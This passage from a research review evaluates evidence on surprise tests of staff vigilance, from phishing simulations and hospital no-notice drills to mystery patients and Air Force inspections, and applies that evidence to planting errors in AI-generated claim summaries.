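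Most of the gap between the teachers' grades and the fair grade was therefore present even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake, and the AI label added a modest amount. The difference between harsh and lenient errors is more useful for planning a drill, because handlers might likewise accept a summary that makes a claim look too weak more readily than one that makes it look too strong. Nobody has tested this with insurance claims, but a drill that planted only errors in the claimant's favour could not detect this tendency.

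Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were more influenced by the AI label, although Goulas and colleagues caution that some of the subgroup estimates overlap. Among participants who had completed a survey on AI at least a week earlier, Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI missed fewer of its errors than people who favoured it. A drill run only with enthusiastic volunteers from a pilot programme would probably overstate how much the rest of the staff miss.

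In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou argues that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Her team is developing a training programme for teachers based on this idea. The grading experiment cannot show whether warnings or practice would help, because it did not test a warning and each teacher saw only one error. Vicente and Matute's third experiment and the Berlin studies support her view better.

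### From volunteers to employees

All these participants had agreed to take part in research, and most were paid small sums for a short task. Vicente and Matute's online participants received about £1.30 for roughly a quarter of an hour, and the teachers' reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. Even the Berlin students, who spent several hours on the simulation, finished within days. No participant had been tricked by their employer or had to decide the following week whether an odd answer was worth reporting. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about how people check advice, but very little about whether repeated deception would damage their trust or whether any improvement would last for months.

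Errors were also unusually common in these experiments. The simulated AI in the tissue task was wrong on one sample in six, and four of the last seven emissions figures were wrong. In Hunter and colleagues' proposal for doctors' emails, only one draft in a thousand would contain a planted mistake. Someone who has approved 999 good drafts may well be less alert than someone who has just seen several bad ones, so the experiments could overstate the share of mistakes that doctors would catch.

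Threat image projection, which inserts fictional weapons into airport X-ray images, is a much older example of planting errors in real work. Screeners know that these tests happen but not when, and they learn immediately whether they caught or missed the fictional weapon. The immediate feedback keeps the test short and lets screeners learn of a mistake while they still remember what they saw. This method may suit a claims office less well, because checking for planted errors would add back some of the work the assistant was meant to save.

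Even at an airport, a high score on projected images does not prove that screeners would find a real weapon. They might have learned to recognise the software's pictures, much as the Berlin students got better at noticing only the type of failure they had already seen. To check, an airport has to compare screeners who work with and without the projected images, or send someone through the checkpoint with a realistic weapon in a bag.

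## Randomised trials of simulated phishing

Randomised trials of simulated phishing mostly test whether employees become harder to fool after they fall for a fake email and then see a lesson. A claims office that wanted to train its handlers with planted errors would need to answer much the same question.

### The UC San Diego Health trial

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses eight months of fake emails that UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, sent to more than 19,500 employees in 2023. About once a month, each employee received one of ten lures. Anyone who clicked the link failed the test, even if they would have stopped before typing in a password.

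The medical centre randomly divided its staff into five groups. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error page, as if the link were broken. In the other four groups, people who clicked were told that the email was simulated phishing and shown a lesson. The lesson was either a static page of tips or a series of interactive questions, and it was either generic or based on the email the person had just clicked. The researchers also randomised the order of the emails, which helped them separate the effect of training from the effect of how difficult each email was to spot.

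Training reduced the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points, from just under 14% to about 12%. After adjustment for the lure, the month and earlier failures, the odds of failing were 9.5% lower in the training groups (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). The benefit is therefore probably real, but amounts to about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 fake emails. Failure rates showed no detectable difference by how recently employees had completed their compulsory annual security course.

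The choice of lure mattered far more. On average, 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about a suspended Outlook account, while 30.8% clicked on one about a supposed change to the vacation policy. Even lures on similar themes gave very different results, as only 7.6% clicked on a message about enrolling for staff benefits.

| Lure | Failure rate, control group | Failure rates, four training groups |
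|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

The share of employees who had clicked on at least one link rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth. This share is cumulative, so it could only rise, though UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* describes the increase as more employees falling for the emails as time went on. Employees received seven or eight emails each, with an average failure rate of about 13%. At that rate, around 65% would have clicked at least once if everyone had been equally susceptible and nobody had changed. The actual figure is somewhat lower because some people click more often than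 others. Still, most people who clicked did so only once, so a single failure is weak evidence about a person.

Few employees paid much attention to the lessons. Depending on the type of lesson, between 37% and 51% of visits to the training page were recorded as ending immediately, although script-blocking software may have caused some of these readings. More than three-quarters of visits lasted less than a minute, and in only 24% did the employee click the button to mark the lesson as complete. Fatigue doesn't seem to explain this, because people completed 23% of first lessons and 24% of later ones. Embedded training also misses everyone who doesn't click the phishing link, which in a typical month was about 90% of the staff.

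### Did completing a lesson help?

People who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who had received interactive lessons without completing any. This difference does not show that making everyone finish the lesson would reduce failures, because the medical centre randomised only who received a lesson, and employees decided for themselves whether to complete it. Those who did may have been more careful or less busy, and might have clicked less often anyway (a selection effect).

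Ho and colleagues give one reason to doubt that selection explains everything. If careful people were more likely to finish any lesson, those who completed a static lesson should also have done better later, but they did not. However, people had to answer every question to complete an interactive lesson, but only had to reach a button at the bottom of the page to complete a static one. The interactive lessons could therefore have selected more careful people.

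Comparing everyone who received interactive lessons with everyone who received static ones avoids this problem. Averaged over the ten lures, the two groups' failure rates were almost identical, at 12.0% and 12.1%. But so few people completed an interactive lesson that even a real benefit would hardly have changed the group's average. Ho and colleagues leave open whether completing an interactive lesson helps, and only a trial in which many more people completed one could answer that.

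### Lessons and reminders

Unlike the control group, employees in the San Diego training groups also learned that they had just failed a test, and that knowledge alone could have produced the 1.7-point improvement. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of the lesson from that of the reminder in a trial with 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. Each employee received three fake emails over six weeks in 2021 and failed a test if they submitted login details on the fake website.

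One group saw a training page as soon as they failed. Another received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would lead to compulsory training. A third group received both, and the control group heard nothing. The table shows how often people in each group failed again.

| Response to a failed test | People who failed at least once | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
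|---|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

People who received any of these responses did significantly better than the control group, and the warning email worked at least as well as the training page. But the numbers are small, and most of the training page's advantage over no response comes from people who failed all three tests, about ten in the control group and one in the training group.

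Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from reminding people about phishing. In interviews, most employees who had failed at least two tests said they had not gone through the lesson, often because they closed the page once they realised it was a test. But the warning emails also contained a threat and involved the manager, and no group received a plain reminder. The trial suggests that the lesson's content added little, but it does not show that a friendly reminder would have worked as well.

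The trial also tested the idea that people learn best immediately after a mistake. Some employees heard about their failure only the next morning and then had a week to complete the training. They did about as well as those who saw the training page at once. However, supervisors made sure that people completed the delayed training, while the immediate training was voluntary, so timing was not the only difference between the groups. Even so, the result does not support the view that training has to follow the click within seconds.

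*Going Spear Phishing* (Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier trial that gave its control group more information. During 2011, 1,359 employees of an organisation in Washington, DC, received three fake emails. Everyone who clicked was told that the email was a spear phish, meaning a scam tailored to its recipients. In four of the five groups, those who clicked also saw a lesson, worded differently for each group. On the first email, 60% of employees clicked. When those who had clicked received another fake email about three months later, 34% of those who had seen a lesson clicked again, compared with 36% of those who had only been told that the first email was a spear phish.

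The difference is not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about an 11-point reduction in clicks to a 6-point increase, which is compatible with the small benefit in San Diego. The result also fits Lain and colleagues' explanation, since a lesson should add little if the control group gets the same reminder. Or any extra alertness may have worn off after three months. Lain and colleagues cite research in which the effects of a phishing exercise lasted only 10 to 30 days.

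Some of Caputo and colleagues' participants closed the training page because they feared it was part of the attack. *'Spear phishers' proving hard to neutralize* (Luce, 2019) reports that the researchers concluded that immediate feedback is not enough if nobody reads it. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a longer trial with 14,733 employees, even found that those who received embedded training failed more often than those who did not.

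### Studies that report larger benefits

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result from 20 companies owned by one European group. Over 12 months, more than 1,300 employees received about 13,000 fake emails. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before resuming regular work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year. Tóth and colleagues attribute the fall to the training.

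The researchers randomly divided employees into 30 groups to vary the emails and make it harder for colleagues to warn one another. All the groups received the training, so there was no control group to show what the failure rate would have been without it.

Several other things could have lowered the rate. The study used 31 email templates, with failure rates from 0% for a parcel notification to 36% for a message that a colleague had mentioned the recipient in Jira, a work-tracking program. A different mix of templates in January and December could by itself have produced a large change. The lowest monthly rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday. New staff also affected the figures, accounting for about a quarter of the failures during hiring periods, when they made up less than 10% of the workforce.

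About 70% of people who failed once did not fail again, which Tóth and colleagues also treat as evidence that immediate feedback works. Employees received about ten emails each, and the average failure rate was 5.1%. If everyone had the same 5.1% chance of failing each time and learned nothing, about 78% of those who failed at all would fail exactly once, so the 70% is no sign of learning. The overall decline may still be partly due to training, especially since the compulsory course ensured that people didn't just close the page, but the study cannot show how much.

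Older studies with positive results have similar weaknesses. *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti-Phishing Training* (Kumaraguru and Sheng, 2008) concluded from a field study at a Portuguese company that the benefits of training seen in laboratories also occur at work. Ho and colleagues object that the study had no true control group. *Measuring the effectiveness of embedded phishing exercises* (Siadati, Palka and colleagues, 2017) used data from 19,180 employees and 115,080 test emails, and tried to correct for several sources of bias. Ho and colleagues note that this study also lacked a randomised control group and had to estimate training's effect with a regression model, which can adjust only for known, measurable differences.

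### Why repeat clicking is hard to interpret

Security teams often track employees who repeatedly fail phishing tests. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a large university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't.

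The same pattern can arise when nobody's behaviour changes, so it does not show that clicking becomes a habit or that the lesson backfires. Suppose 80% of staff click on 5% of fake emails, the other 20% click on 30%, and the lesson has no effect on either group. Among 1,000 employees, 40 of the careful majority and 60 of the more susceptible minority would click on the first email. Two of those 40 and 18 of those 60 would also click on the second, a rate of 20%. Of the 900 who did not click on the first email, 80 would click on the second, or 9%. These rates almost exactly match the university's figures.

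The records also contain no suitable comparison group. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, and nobody else did, so the effect of the lesson is mixed up with whatever made the person click. Hydari and colleagues tried to separate the two statistically, and estimate that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. A simple analysis that ignores both problems gives 11.6 points.

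Their conclusion that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people holds only at the lower end of their range, where these differences explain nearly 90% of the simple estimate. At the upper end, the adjustments remove only about 40% of it. The uncertainty matters because an employee who is always susceptible may need better technical protection or a lighter workload, whereas one who has picked up a bad habit might benefit from different training.

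Hydari and colleagues also found more repeat clicking when successive emails used similar tactics. The estimated effect of an earlier click rose from 4.1 points when the emails shared no tactics to 11.1 when they shared all of them. The effect fell almost to zero when the lesson encouraged people to report suspicious emails and also either appealed to emotions or explained the mental shortcuts behind the mistake. These findings suggest useful ideas for a trial, but the university did not assign the lessons at random. For example, the emotional lessons appeared only after emails designed to arouse curiosity, so the type of email could account for part of the difference.

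The same problem would arise in a claims office that gave extra training to every handler who missed a planted error. At the next drill, these handlers would probably still miss more errors than their colleagues, even if the training had helped. They would also probably do better than before even if the training had not helped, because some would have missed the first error through bad luck. To find out whether the training works, the office would have to give it to a random half of those who missed an error and compare the two halves at the next drill.

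### Choosing the errors and reminding the staff

In *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, a talk about the San Diego trial, Dameff and Mirian (2025) called on employers to stop punishing people who fail. They also summed up the importance of difficulty as "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" The same applies to planted errors, since Beck and colleagues' participants caught swapped digits far more often than misapplied reporting rules. A manager could plant swapped digits to make an office look safe, or misapplied rules to make it look as if it needs a training budget.

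Testing fake emails beforehand does not always ensure that they are equally difficult to spot. Caputo and colleagues asked 50 employees to rate six fake emails for realism and chose three with the same average score. The first, a notice about a changed timecard, caught many more people than expected. The researchers then wrote new emails that appeared to come from outside the organisation, and the next one caught 32% of employees, about half as many as the timecard notice.

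An office that wants to track its failure rate over time should therefore prepare varied errors to plant and randomise which handlers see which ones in each round, as the San Diego trial did with its lures. If it planted wrong dates in March and missing letters in September, the failure rate could triple without any change in how carefully people read. An outsider who did not know what the errors were would also learn little from a single overall failure rate, and more from results for each type of error.

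If simulated phishing helps mainly by reminding people, an office might get much of the benefit without deceiving anyone. Once a month it could show the handlers a wrong summary from a real case and ask them to find the mistake. Lain and colleagues similarly propose replacing surprise phishing tests with drills that use emails openly labelled as tests, with a request to report them. Such an exercise would not measure ordinary vigilance, but the office could still run an occasional surprise test to do that.

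This idea warrants caution for two reasons. The Swiss employees received their reminder after failing a surprise test, and it may have worked because failing embarrassed them or because their manager had seen them fail. Reminders may also be more useful for phishing than for AI errors. The employees who kept failing generally knew what a phishing email looks like but had not been paying attention. Claims handlers may not know how an AI summary typically goes wrong, or may lack the time to open the original file. A reminder to be careful would do little about either problem, but a good lesson might help with the first and a lighter workload with the second.

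### No trial of surprise itself

These studies compared different responses to a failed test, but none of the participants knew when the fake emails would arrive. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned employees to announced or unannounced phishing tests. The evidence therefore shows that embedded training adds little to a surprise test, but not whether an announced exercise would train people just as well.

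Participants in most of the tests also had general notice. Staff in San Diego, at the Swiss company and at the European group knew that their employer ran phishing simulations. Caputo and colleagues' participants had agreed, by not opting out, to take part in an unspecified "security study". Even so, almost a third of San Diego staff clicked on the fake vacation policy. An employer can evidently tell people about its testing programme and still catch many of them. Without a comparison group that knew nothing about the tests, however, nobody can say how much the notice lowered the failure rate.

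A trial of the effect of surprise would be fairly simple to design. One group of employees would receive practice emails labelled as tests, another would receive the same emails without a label and learn afterwards that they were fake, and a third would get only a written reminder. Some weeks later, all three groups would receive the same unannounced email. A claims office could run a similar trial with wrong summaries. However, the trial would need about 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in San Diego with a single final test. One office could detect only a much larger difference, so the trial would probably need a very large employer or several smaller ones working together.

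## No-notice drills in hospitals

Two research groups have compared announced and unannounced simulated emergencies in hospitals, but researchers have not run a trial of this kind for phishing tests. Freund, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *Unannounced vs announced in situ simulation of emergency teams*, planned 16 standardised simulations in an emergency department, one announced and one unannounced on each of eight dates. Eleven took place, with teams made up of whoever was on call, including doctors, nurses, porters and secretaries.

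| Participants' opinion | Unannounced | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Learning was good or very good | 27 of 47 (57%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Simulation was stressful or unpleasant | 2 of 47 (4%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |

Neither difference was statistically significant. For learning, the 95% confidence interval runs from an 11-point advantage for surprise to a 28-point advantage for notice, so either approach could be considerably better. The learning results are also self-reported and may not match what people can do afterwards.

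The stress result is surprising because more people disliked the simulations they had been warned about. According to *GENESISS 2*, a review of standards for in situ simulation, "announced" here meant one hour's warning, which gives people time to worry but little time to prepare. The published p-value is 0.06, while a simple comparison of the two percentages gives about 0.01, so the published test presumably used the full range of answers or allowed for similar answers within teams.

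Truchot, Raymond-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *IN SITU*, object that staff would have expected the second simulation because both kinds were held on the same day. In their own study at a Quebec trauma centre, staff did not know that unannounced simulations were possible, at least until the first one. Between March and October 2021, they held 13 announced and five unannounced sessions on cardiac arrest and severe injury, then interviewed 13 of the 84 participants.

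Staff who were interviewed preferred notice. They had time for a thorough debrief after an announced session, but had to hurry back to their patients after an unannounced one. One healthcare assistant said that leaving for a simulation made colleagues unhappy because they had to fill in. A senior nurse said of others on the ward, "When they see it's a manikin, they leave," and explained this as a protest against poor working conditions. Staff saw the sessions as imposed by management, although the organisers were doctors, residents and nurses with no connection to the hospital's management.

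This preference may have had more to do with how the sessions were organised than with surprise. People volunteered for the announced sessions and came in before their shift, while the unannounced ones took them away from their work during a pandemic. A claims office that ran an unannounced exercise when handlers had a full queue could expect similar complaints, even if nobody minded the lack of notice.

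*Unannounced in situ simulation of obstetric emergencies* (Sørensen, Lottrup and colleagues, 2014) tracked staff opinion before and after a hospital introduced surprise simulations. The researchers scheduled ten for 2007, and five took place. The share of staff who thought the simulations were a good idea rose from 70% before to 89% after. Beforehand, 26% expected them to be stressful and unpleasant, and afterwards 33% said they were. The researchers call this increase significant, although a simple comparison of the percentages gives a p-value of about 0.18. A quarter of midwives said they were anxious about the simulations, but no obstetricians did.

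Most of the 153 people who answered the second survey had probably not been in a simulation, since the researchers selected only 23 staff to take part. The results therefore mainly describe what it is like to work in a department that runs surprise drills. This makes them quite relevant to an office considering planted errors, where everyone would work under the programme but few might meet an error in any given week. The department had also given staff general notice that simulations would happen within a certain period. Many staff evidently approved of surprise drills but still found them unpleasant.

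### Cancelled drills and real patients

*Design of simulation-based medical education* (Sørensen, Østergaard and colleagues, 2017), a later review, reports that hospitals cancel between 28% and 67% of unannounced simulations, typically because there are too many patients or too few staff. In Quebec, the organisers cancelled four of nine unannounced sessions, two because exhausted nurses refused to take part and two because there weren't enough nurses to spare. They also cancelled four of 17 announced sessions, all because of infection-control rules.

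Cancelling a drill protects patients, who could otherwise wait longer while staff treat a mannequin. Other precautions include bringing in extra staff and agreeing in advance on "no go" rules, such as not starting when the ward is too busy. Sørensen and colleagues' review also recommends labels reading "Simulation only", because someone could later give a real patient fake medication left over from a drill.

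Truchot and colleagues measured the effects on real patients. In the six hours after a session, an average of 8.4 patients left the emergency department without seeing a doctor if the session was unannounced, compared with about 4.3 if it was announced. The difference was statistically significant, but surprise probably did not cause it. In the six hours before the sessions, the averages were 3.8 for unannounced sessions and 0.8 for announced ones, so the increases were similar, at 4.6 and about 3.5. Nearly all the announced sessions began between 6:45 and 8 in the morning, after a quiet night, while the unannounced ones began later in the day.

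These precautions also make a drill less representative. The Quebec organisers chose quieter moments, and they acknowledge that they may have missed serious faults that appear only when the department is very busy. If the claims office called off its exercise whenever the queue got long, it would measure how often handlers miss errors when they have the most time to check. It would do better to plant fewer errors on busy days, rather than none, and to report results for busy and quiet days separately.

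### Real wards and surprise

Unannounced simulations usually take place on the real ward, so people can easily mistake the benefits of the setting for benefits of surprise. A randomised trial from 2015, described in a review by Sørensen and colleagues, helps to separate the two. It assigned 100 maternity and anaesthesia staff to announced simulations of emergencies, either on the real ward or in rooms set up for the purpose elsewhere in the hospital.

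Participants on the real ward found the scenarios more authentic, but the groups did not differ detectably in knowledge, stress, attitudes to safety or teamwork. The only practical difference was that people on the real ward suggested more organisational changes, especially to equipment. A hospital can therefore gain something from the real setting even if it announces the drill.

The review goes further and concludes that unannounced simulations appear to produce more organisational learning than announced ones. But for this it cites this trial and an interview study of the same participants, none of whom had an unannounced simulation. The review also states that no study had yet compared announced and unannounced simulations.

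The Quebec study has since compared announced and unannounced sessions. Observers found 14 hidden faults in the 13 announced sessions and five in the five unannounced ones, or about one per session either way. But five sessions are too few to estimate the unannounced rate precisely. It could be anywhere from one fault every three sessions to more than two per session, so surprise could still make a large difference.

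Studies that ran only unannounced simulations confirm that such simulations reveal serious problems. Walker, Sevdalis and colleagues (2012), in *Unannounced in situ simulations*, staged cardiac arrests in London and found faults that might have injured or killed a real patient. Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues, in *In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest*, found almost one system error per simulation and judged that most would have made treatment worse, for example by delaying it.

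Surprise probably matters most in the first few minutes. *Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation* points out that an unannounced drill shows whether the team can find the patient from the operator's message, who turns up, and whether anyone takes charge. A team with notice may already be at the bedside. Surprise matters less for finding equipment problems. In one simulation on a labour ward, the team gave effective chest compressions but could not quickly find a scalpel, because the hospital had no standard place for one outside the operating theatre. An announced drill could have revealed the same problem, unless someone had fetched a scalpel beforehand.

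Hospitals don't always fix the faults they find. *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation* reports that some simulation programmes have resolved most of the faults they found, while others have resolved few. Surprising staff is hard to justify if nobody has the time or authority to act on the results.

### Mystery patients in New York

Between December 2015 and May 2016, New York City's health department sent actors into emergency departments to test how well staff recognised infectious diseases. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) reports 95 of these "mystery patient" drills at 49 hospitals. Some actors had a painted rash and described a trip to Europe, which suggested measles. Others pretended to have respiratory symptoms and to have been to the Middle East, which suggested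 Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a dangerous viral infection. Staff were supposed to give the patient a mask and move them to an isolation room.

The health department had offered the drills to 50 hospitals, and 49 agreed. At each one, up to two employees, called trusted agents, helped arrange the visit, and no other staff knew about it. An evaluator came in separately with one of the trusted agents and recorded times and precautions. The actor playing the patient was also the exercise controller and could end the drill at any moment. The drill normally ended after a doctor or other clinician made a first assessment. If the actor waited more than 30 minutes without triage, the drill ended and the hospital failed. After each drill, everyone involved took part in a debrief.

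Staff masked and isolated the patient in 74 of the 95 drills (78%). The median time from arrival was 1.5 minutes to masking and 8.5 minutes to isolation, but the slowest cases took 47 and 57 minutes. Staff often missed some basic precautions even when they masked and isolated the patient. For example, only 36% of staff cleaned their hands.

Nineteen hospitals (39%) failed at least one drill, but they were not necessarily worse than the others. Each hospital had about two drills, and if all had the same 22% chance of failing each one, about 39% would fail at least once. The results are good evidence about the city's hospitals as a group, but two drills per hospital are far too few to rank them.

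The actors reported their symptoms and travel only when staff prompted them. Staff masked and isolated the patient in 71 of the 81 drills in which they obtained a travel history, but in only three of the 14 in which they didn't. Asking about travel probably helped, but the drills can't prove it, since staff who already suspected an infection may have been more likely to ask. Many of the failures happened before anyone recognised a problem. A mystery patient is therefore more like a wrong AI summary than a simulated cardiac arrest is, because the patient and the summary can both look routine until somebody checks.

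A second New York programme ran 50 drills at 41 community health centres, which mostly provide primary care. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) describes the drills, which used actors who appeared to have measles or a flu-like illness.

| | Hospitals | Community health centres |
|---|---|---|
| Patients masked | 84 of 95 (88%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |
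| Measles patients masked | 45 of 53 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| MERS or flu patients masked | 39 of 42 (93%) | 28 of 30 (93%) |
| Patients isolated | 76 of 95 (80%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |

The health centres' higher isolation rate does not show that they were better prepared. They only had to put the patient in a closed room, while the hospitals had to use a special room for airborne infections. Before the drills, each centre also chose its own scenario, and the organisers told staff to follow their infection-control procedures. If an actor at a health centre waited 15 minutes without being seen, a trusted agent asked the triage staff to call the patient, without revealing the drill, and the exercise continued, whereas a long enough wait at a hospital counted as a failure.

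Staff at the health centres were much less likely to mask measles patients than flu patients. They may have associated masks with coughing, and a measles patient with a rash and a fever may not cough. A programme that used only flu-like patients would have missed this gap.

The health centres held three rounds of drills over 20 months, which gave some evidence of whether practice helped. The share of patients who got a mask from the first person they met rose from 47% to 75%. But the share of cases that were flu, which was easier to recognise, also rose from 58% to 81%, and this alone would explain about eight of the 28 points. Among the 13 clinic networks that took part more than once, the speed and quality of screening and isolation did not change significantly. This is a weak test of training because the organisers preferred to send the actor to a different clinic in the same network each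 time.

About 95% of 132 participants agreed that the drill was realistic and had made them better prepared. This suggests that deception need not cause lasting resentment, but some of the ratings probably came from people who ran the drills. All participants also gave their ratings after a debrief with the organisers, which may have made them reluctant to criticise the drill.

### RAND's mass-casualty exercise

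RAND, a research organisation, developed a no-notice exercise without deception for the US health department. Waxman, Chan and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Assessing and Improving Hospital Mass-Casualty Preparedness*. The exercise simulates the first 75 minutes after a bombing or similar disaster. Hospital leaders agree to a one-week window, and only one employee, the trusted insider, knows the exact time. Four clinicians from outside the hospital walk into the emergency department, explain that an exercise is about to begin, and wait for the staff to agree, if necessary after checking with a supervisor. They then run the exercise. The staff know that the emergency is simulated, unlike staff in an armed-intruder drill who take an actor for a real attacker.

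The exercise protects patients mainly by leaving them where they are. The injured exist only on printed lists, which the assessors hand over every 15 minutes, and as few as two people from the emergency department need to take part. They sort the new arrivals by severity and have to find beds elsewhere in the hospital for the serious cases, with help from the hospital's command centre. A spreadsheet tracks the number of places left:

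places available = treatment spaces − patients with serious or critical conditions

Suppose a department has 40 spaces and 34 such patients, which leaves six places. If 15 more arrive, the department is nine places short, and the staff have to find beds for at least nine patients. They must name a specific bed for each one rather than say that the hospital would make room. The calculation assumes that patients move as soon as someone finds a bed, which makes the exercise easier than a real disaster.

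RAND piloted the exercise at nine hospitals. Communication between the emergency department and the command centre almost always broke down. The command centre rarely knew how many patients had arrived, and the emergency department often learned late that beds were available. RAND ran the pilots to improve the exercise and had promised not to keep results for individual hospitals, so there are no failure rates to compare. No hospital tried the same exercise with notice. Waxman and colleagues do not think the test alone caused the communication problem, but staff who expected the exercise might have arranged a telephone line in advance.

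Several hospitals refused to take part without notice, and some that agreed were anxious beforehand. In the first pilots, the outside assessors did not absorb the written instructions, and adding more detail made this worse. RAND replaced most of the paperwork with a spreadsheet that listed what the assessors should do and read aloud at each step. An office that plants errors in AI output would need similarly simple instructions for its trusted agents, who may have to decide within seconds whether to stop a payment or a letter.

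### Applying hospital drills to AI failures

Hospital drills are a fairly good model for exercises that withdraw an AI tool. Management could agree to a one-week window, then send someone into the claims office during that week to announce that the assistant is unavailable for the next hour. As in RAND's exercise, staff would know at once that it was a test. Management could still see whether staff know whom to call and can work from the original files, and whether supervisors have an accurate picture of the backlog. If staff believed the outage was real, the exercise would also test how they report it, but it would add little else.

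This kind of drill is harder to run with wrong AI summaries. The mystery patient drills show that a no-notice test can measure whether people notice a problem, but triage staff are already looking for signs of illness in the person in front of them. A claims handler has no similar prompt to doubt a fluent summary. The hospital drills also last an hour at most, which is short enough for trusted agents to watch the patient throughout. They couldn't watch every altered summary for several weeks, so the office would need software that automatically holds back each affected decision. Hospital staff learn what happened the same day, but handlers might spend weeks wondering which summaries were real. Stress ratings from half-hour simulations are a poor guide to how that would feel.

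A claims office could follow the example of the fictional mystery patients and insert an invented claim, with a complete file and a faulty summary, rather than alter the summary of a real claim. A handler who missed the error would harm no claimant, and nobody would have to trace a real decision afterwards. The invented files would have to be convincing, and handlers would lose some time to them, as the New York staff did when they examined healthy actors.

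## No-notice exercises in military and emergency command

Hospitals tend to cancel surprise drills when wards get busy. Armed forces have more reason to test people at bad moments, because an enemy is unlikely to wait for a convenient time. They have also learned that units prepare for inspections they know are coming. A scheduled inspection therefore shows how well a unit can prepare, but may not reveal much about its condition the rest of the year.

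### Preparing for the inspectors

RAND's *Charting the Course for a New Air Force Inspection System* (2013) describes this problem in the US Air Force. A wing, which has at least 1,000 people, typically had about a year's notice of a compliance inspection. As many as 100 inspectors then spent about a week checking whether it followed the rules. Even a "no-notice" inspection came with up to 72 hours' warning, so that the base could arrange beds and vehicles for the inspectors.

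In 2011, RAND researchers held focus groups with 71 inspectors and assistants, and spoke to 96 members of three wings that had just been inspected. One officer described putting "all the junk on your desk into a drawer" until the inspectors left. A non-commissioned officer said the system was "training airmen to fake it". Wings also prepared elaborate briefing books and painted buildings that didn't need painting.

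Some inspectors avoided this problem without surprising anyone. They assumed that a wing spent about nine months preparing, so they ignored the records from those months and looked at older ones. A claims office could likewise check how handlers dealt with real errors in last year's AI summaries, though this would take a lot of rereading if the assistant rarely made mistakes. RAND cautions that old records may reflect the work of people who have since left.

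The people RAND spoke to generally wanted more no-notice inspections. They expected wings to follow the rules all year while spending less effort on preparation. RAND points out that these hopes seem to conflict, since staying ready all the time should take more work than getting ready occasionally. Participants answered that much of the preparation was polish, which no wing could keep up permanently. Some added that surprise would work only with smaller inspection teams and something close to a pass-or-fail grade, so that a wing gained nothing by looking outstanding. Inspectors would also have to accept that a wing looks less impressive on an ordinary day than after rehearsing.

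This is informed opinion, and RAND did not compare wings inspected with and without notice. The wing members had also just had a large announced inspection, which may have made any alternative look attractive. Still, one officer suggested, as Hunter and colleagues later did about AI, that widespread failure may be the organisation's fault. If ten bases in a row failed a surprise inspection, headquarters might realise that it had given them more work than their staff could do.

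The reform that followed had as much to do with workload as with surprise. The Air Force had six types of inspection in 1947 and more than 97 types of inspection, assessment and evaluation by 2010, when a wing commander could expect outsiders to be carrying one out on 57% of days. In 2013, the Air Force gave wing commanders more responsibility for inspecting their own units. The Air Force's director of inspections said commanders could now focus on "mission readiness, not inspection readiness" (*Inspection Process Revamped*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). According to a U.S. Air Force article, each wing's own inspectors would check continuously, using a mix of scheduled, short-notice and no-notice inspections. In *So long Inspection Prep!*, Beyer (2014) welcomed the end of "painting the grass green" for visitors. Beyer worked for a wing's inspection office, so the article shows what the reform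 was meant to achieve but is weak evidence that it succeeded.

In January 2026, the Air Force announced that it was bringing back surprise inspections of combat readiness. *Air Force Orders No-Notice Readiness Inspections to Hold Commanders to Account*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Lieutenant General Scott Pleus, the acting vice chief of staff: "If they fail an inspection, that is a commander's fault." Pleus said that the Air Force would not return to its old practice of sending dozens of inspectors to a unit, but he did not say how often the new inspections would take place. Slayton (2026) reports in *Air Force to bring back 'no-notice' combat readiness inspections* that the Air Force had just cut a separate review of standards from four times a year to once, after airmen complained about too much checking.

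Blaming the commander makes sense if the commander could have fixed the problem, but a squadron commander may have no way to get missing spare parts. Military Times' *US Air Force eyes inspections, spare parts funding to boost readiness* (2026) reports that only 62% of aircraft were fit for their missions in the 2024 financial year, and that Pleus himself called for more spare parts. A surprise inspection that finds a squadron's aircraft can't fly doesn't show who is responsible.

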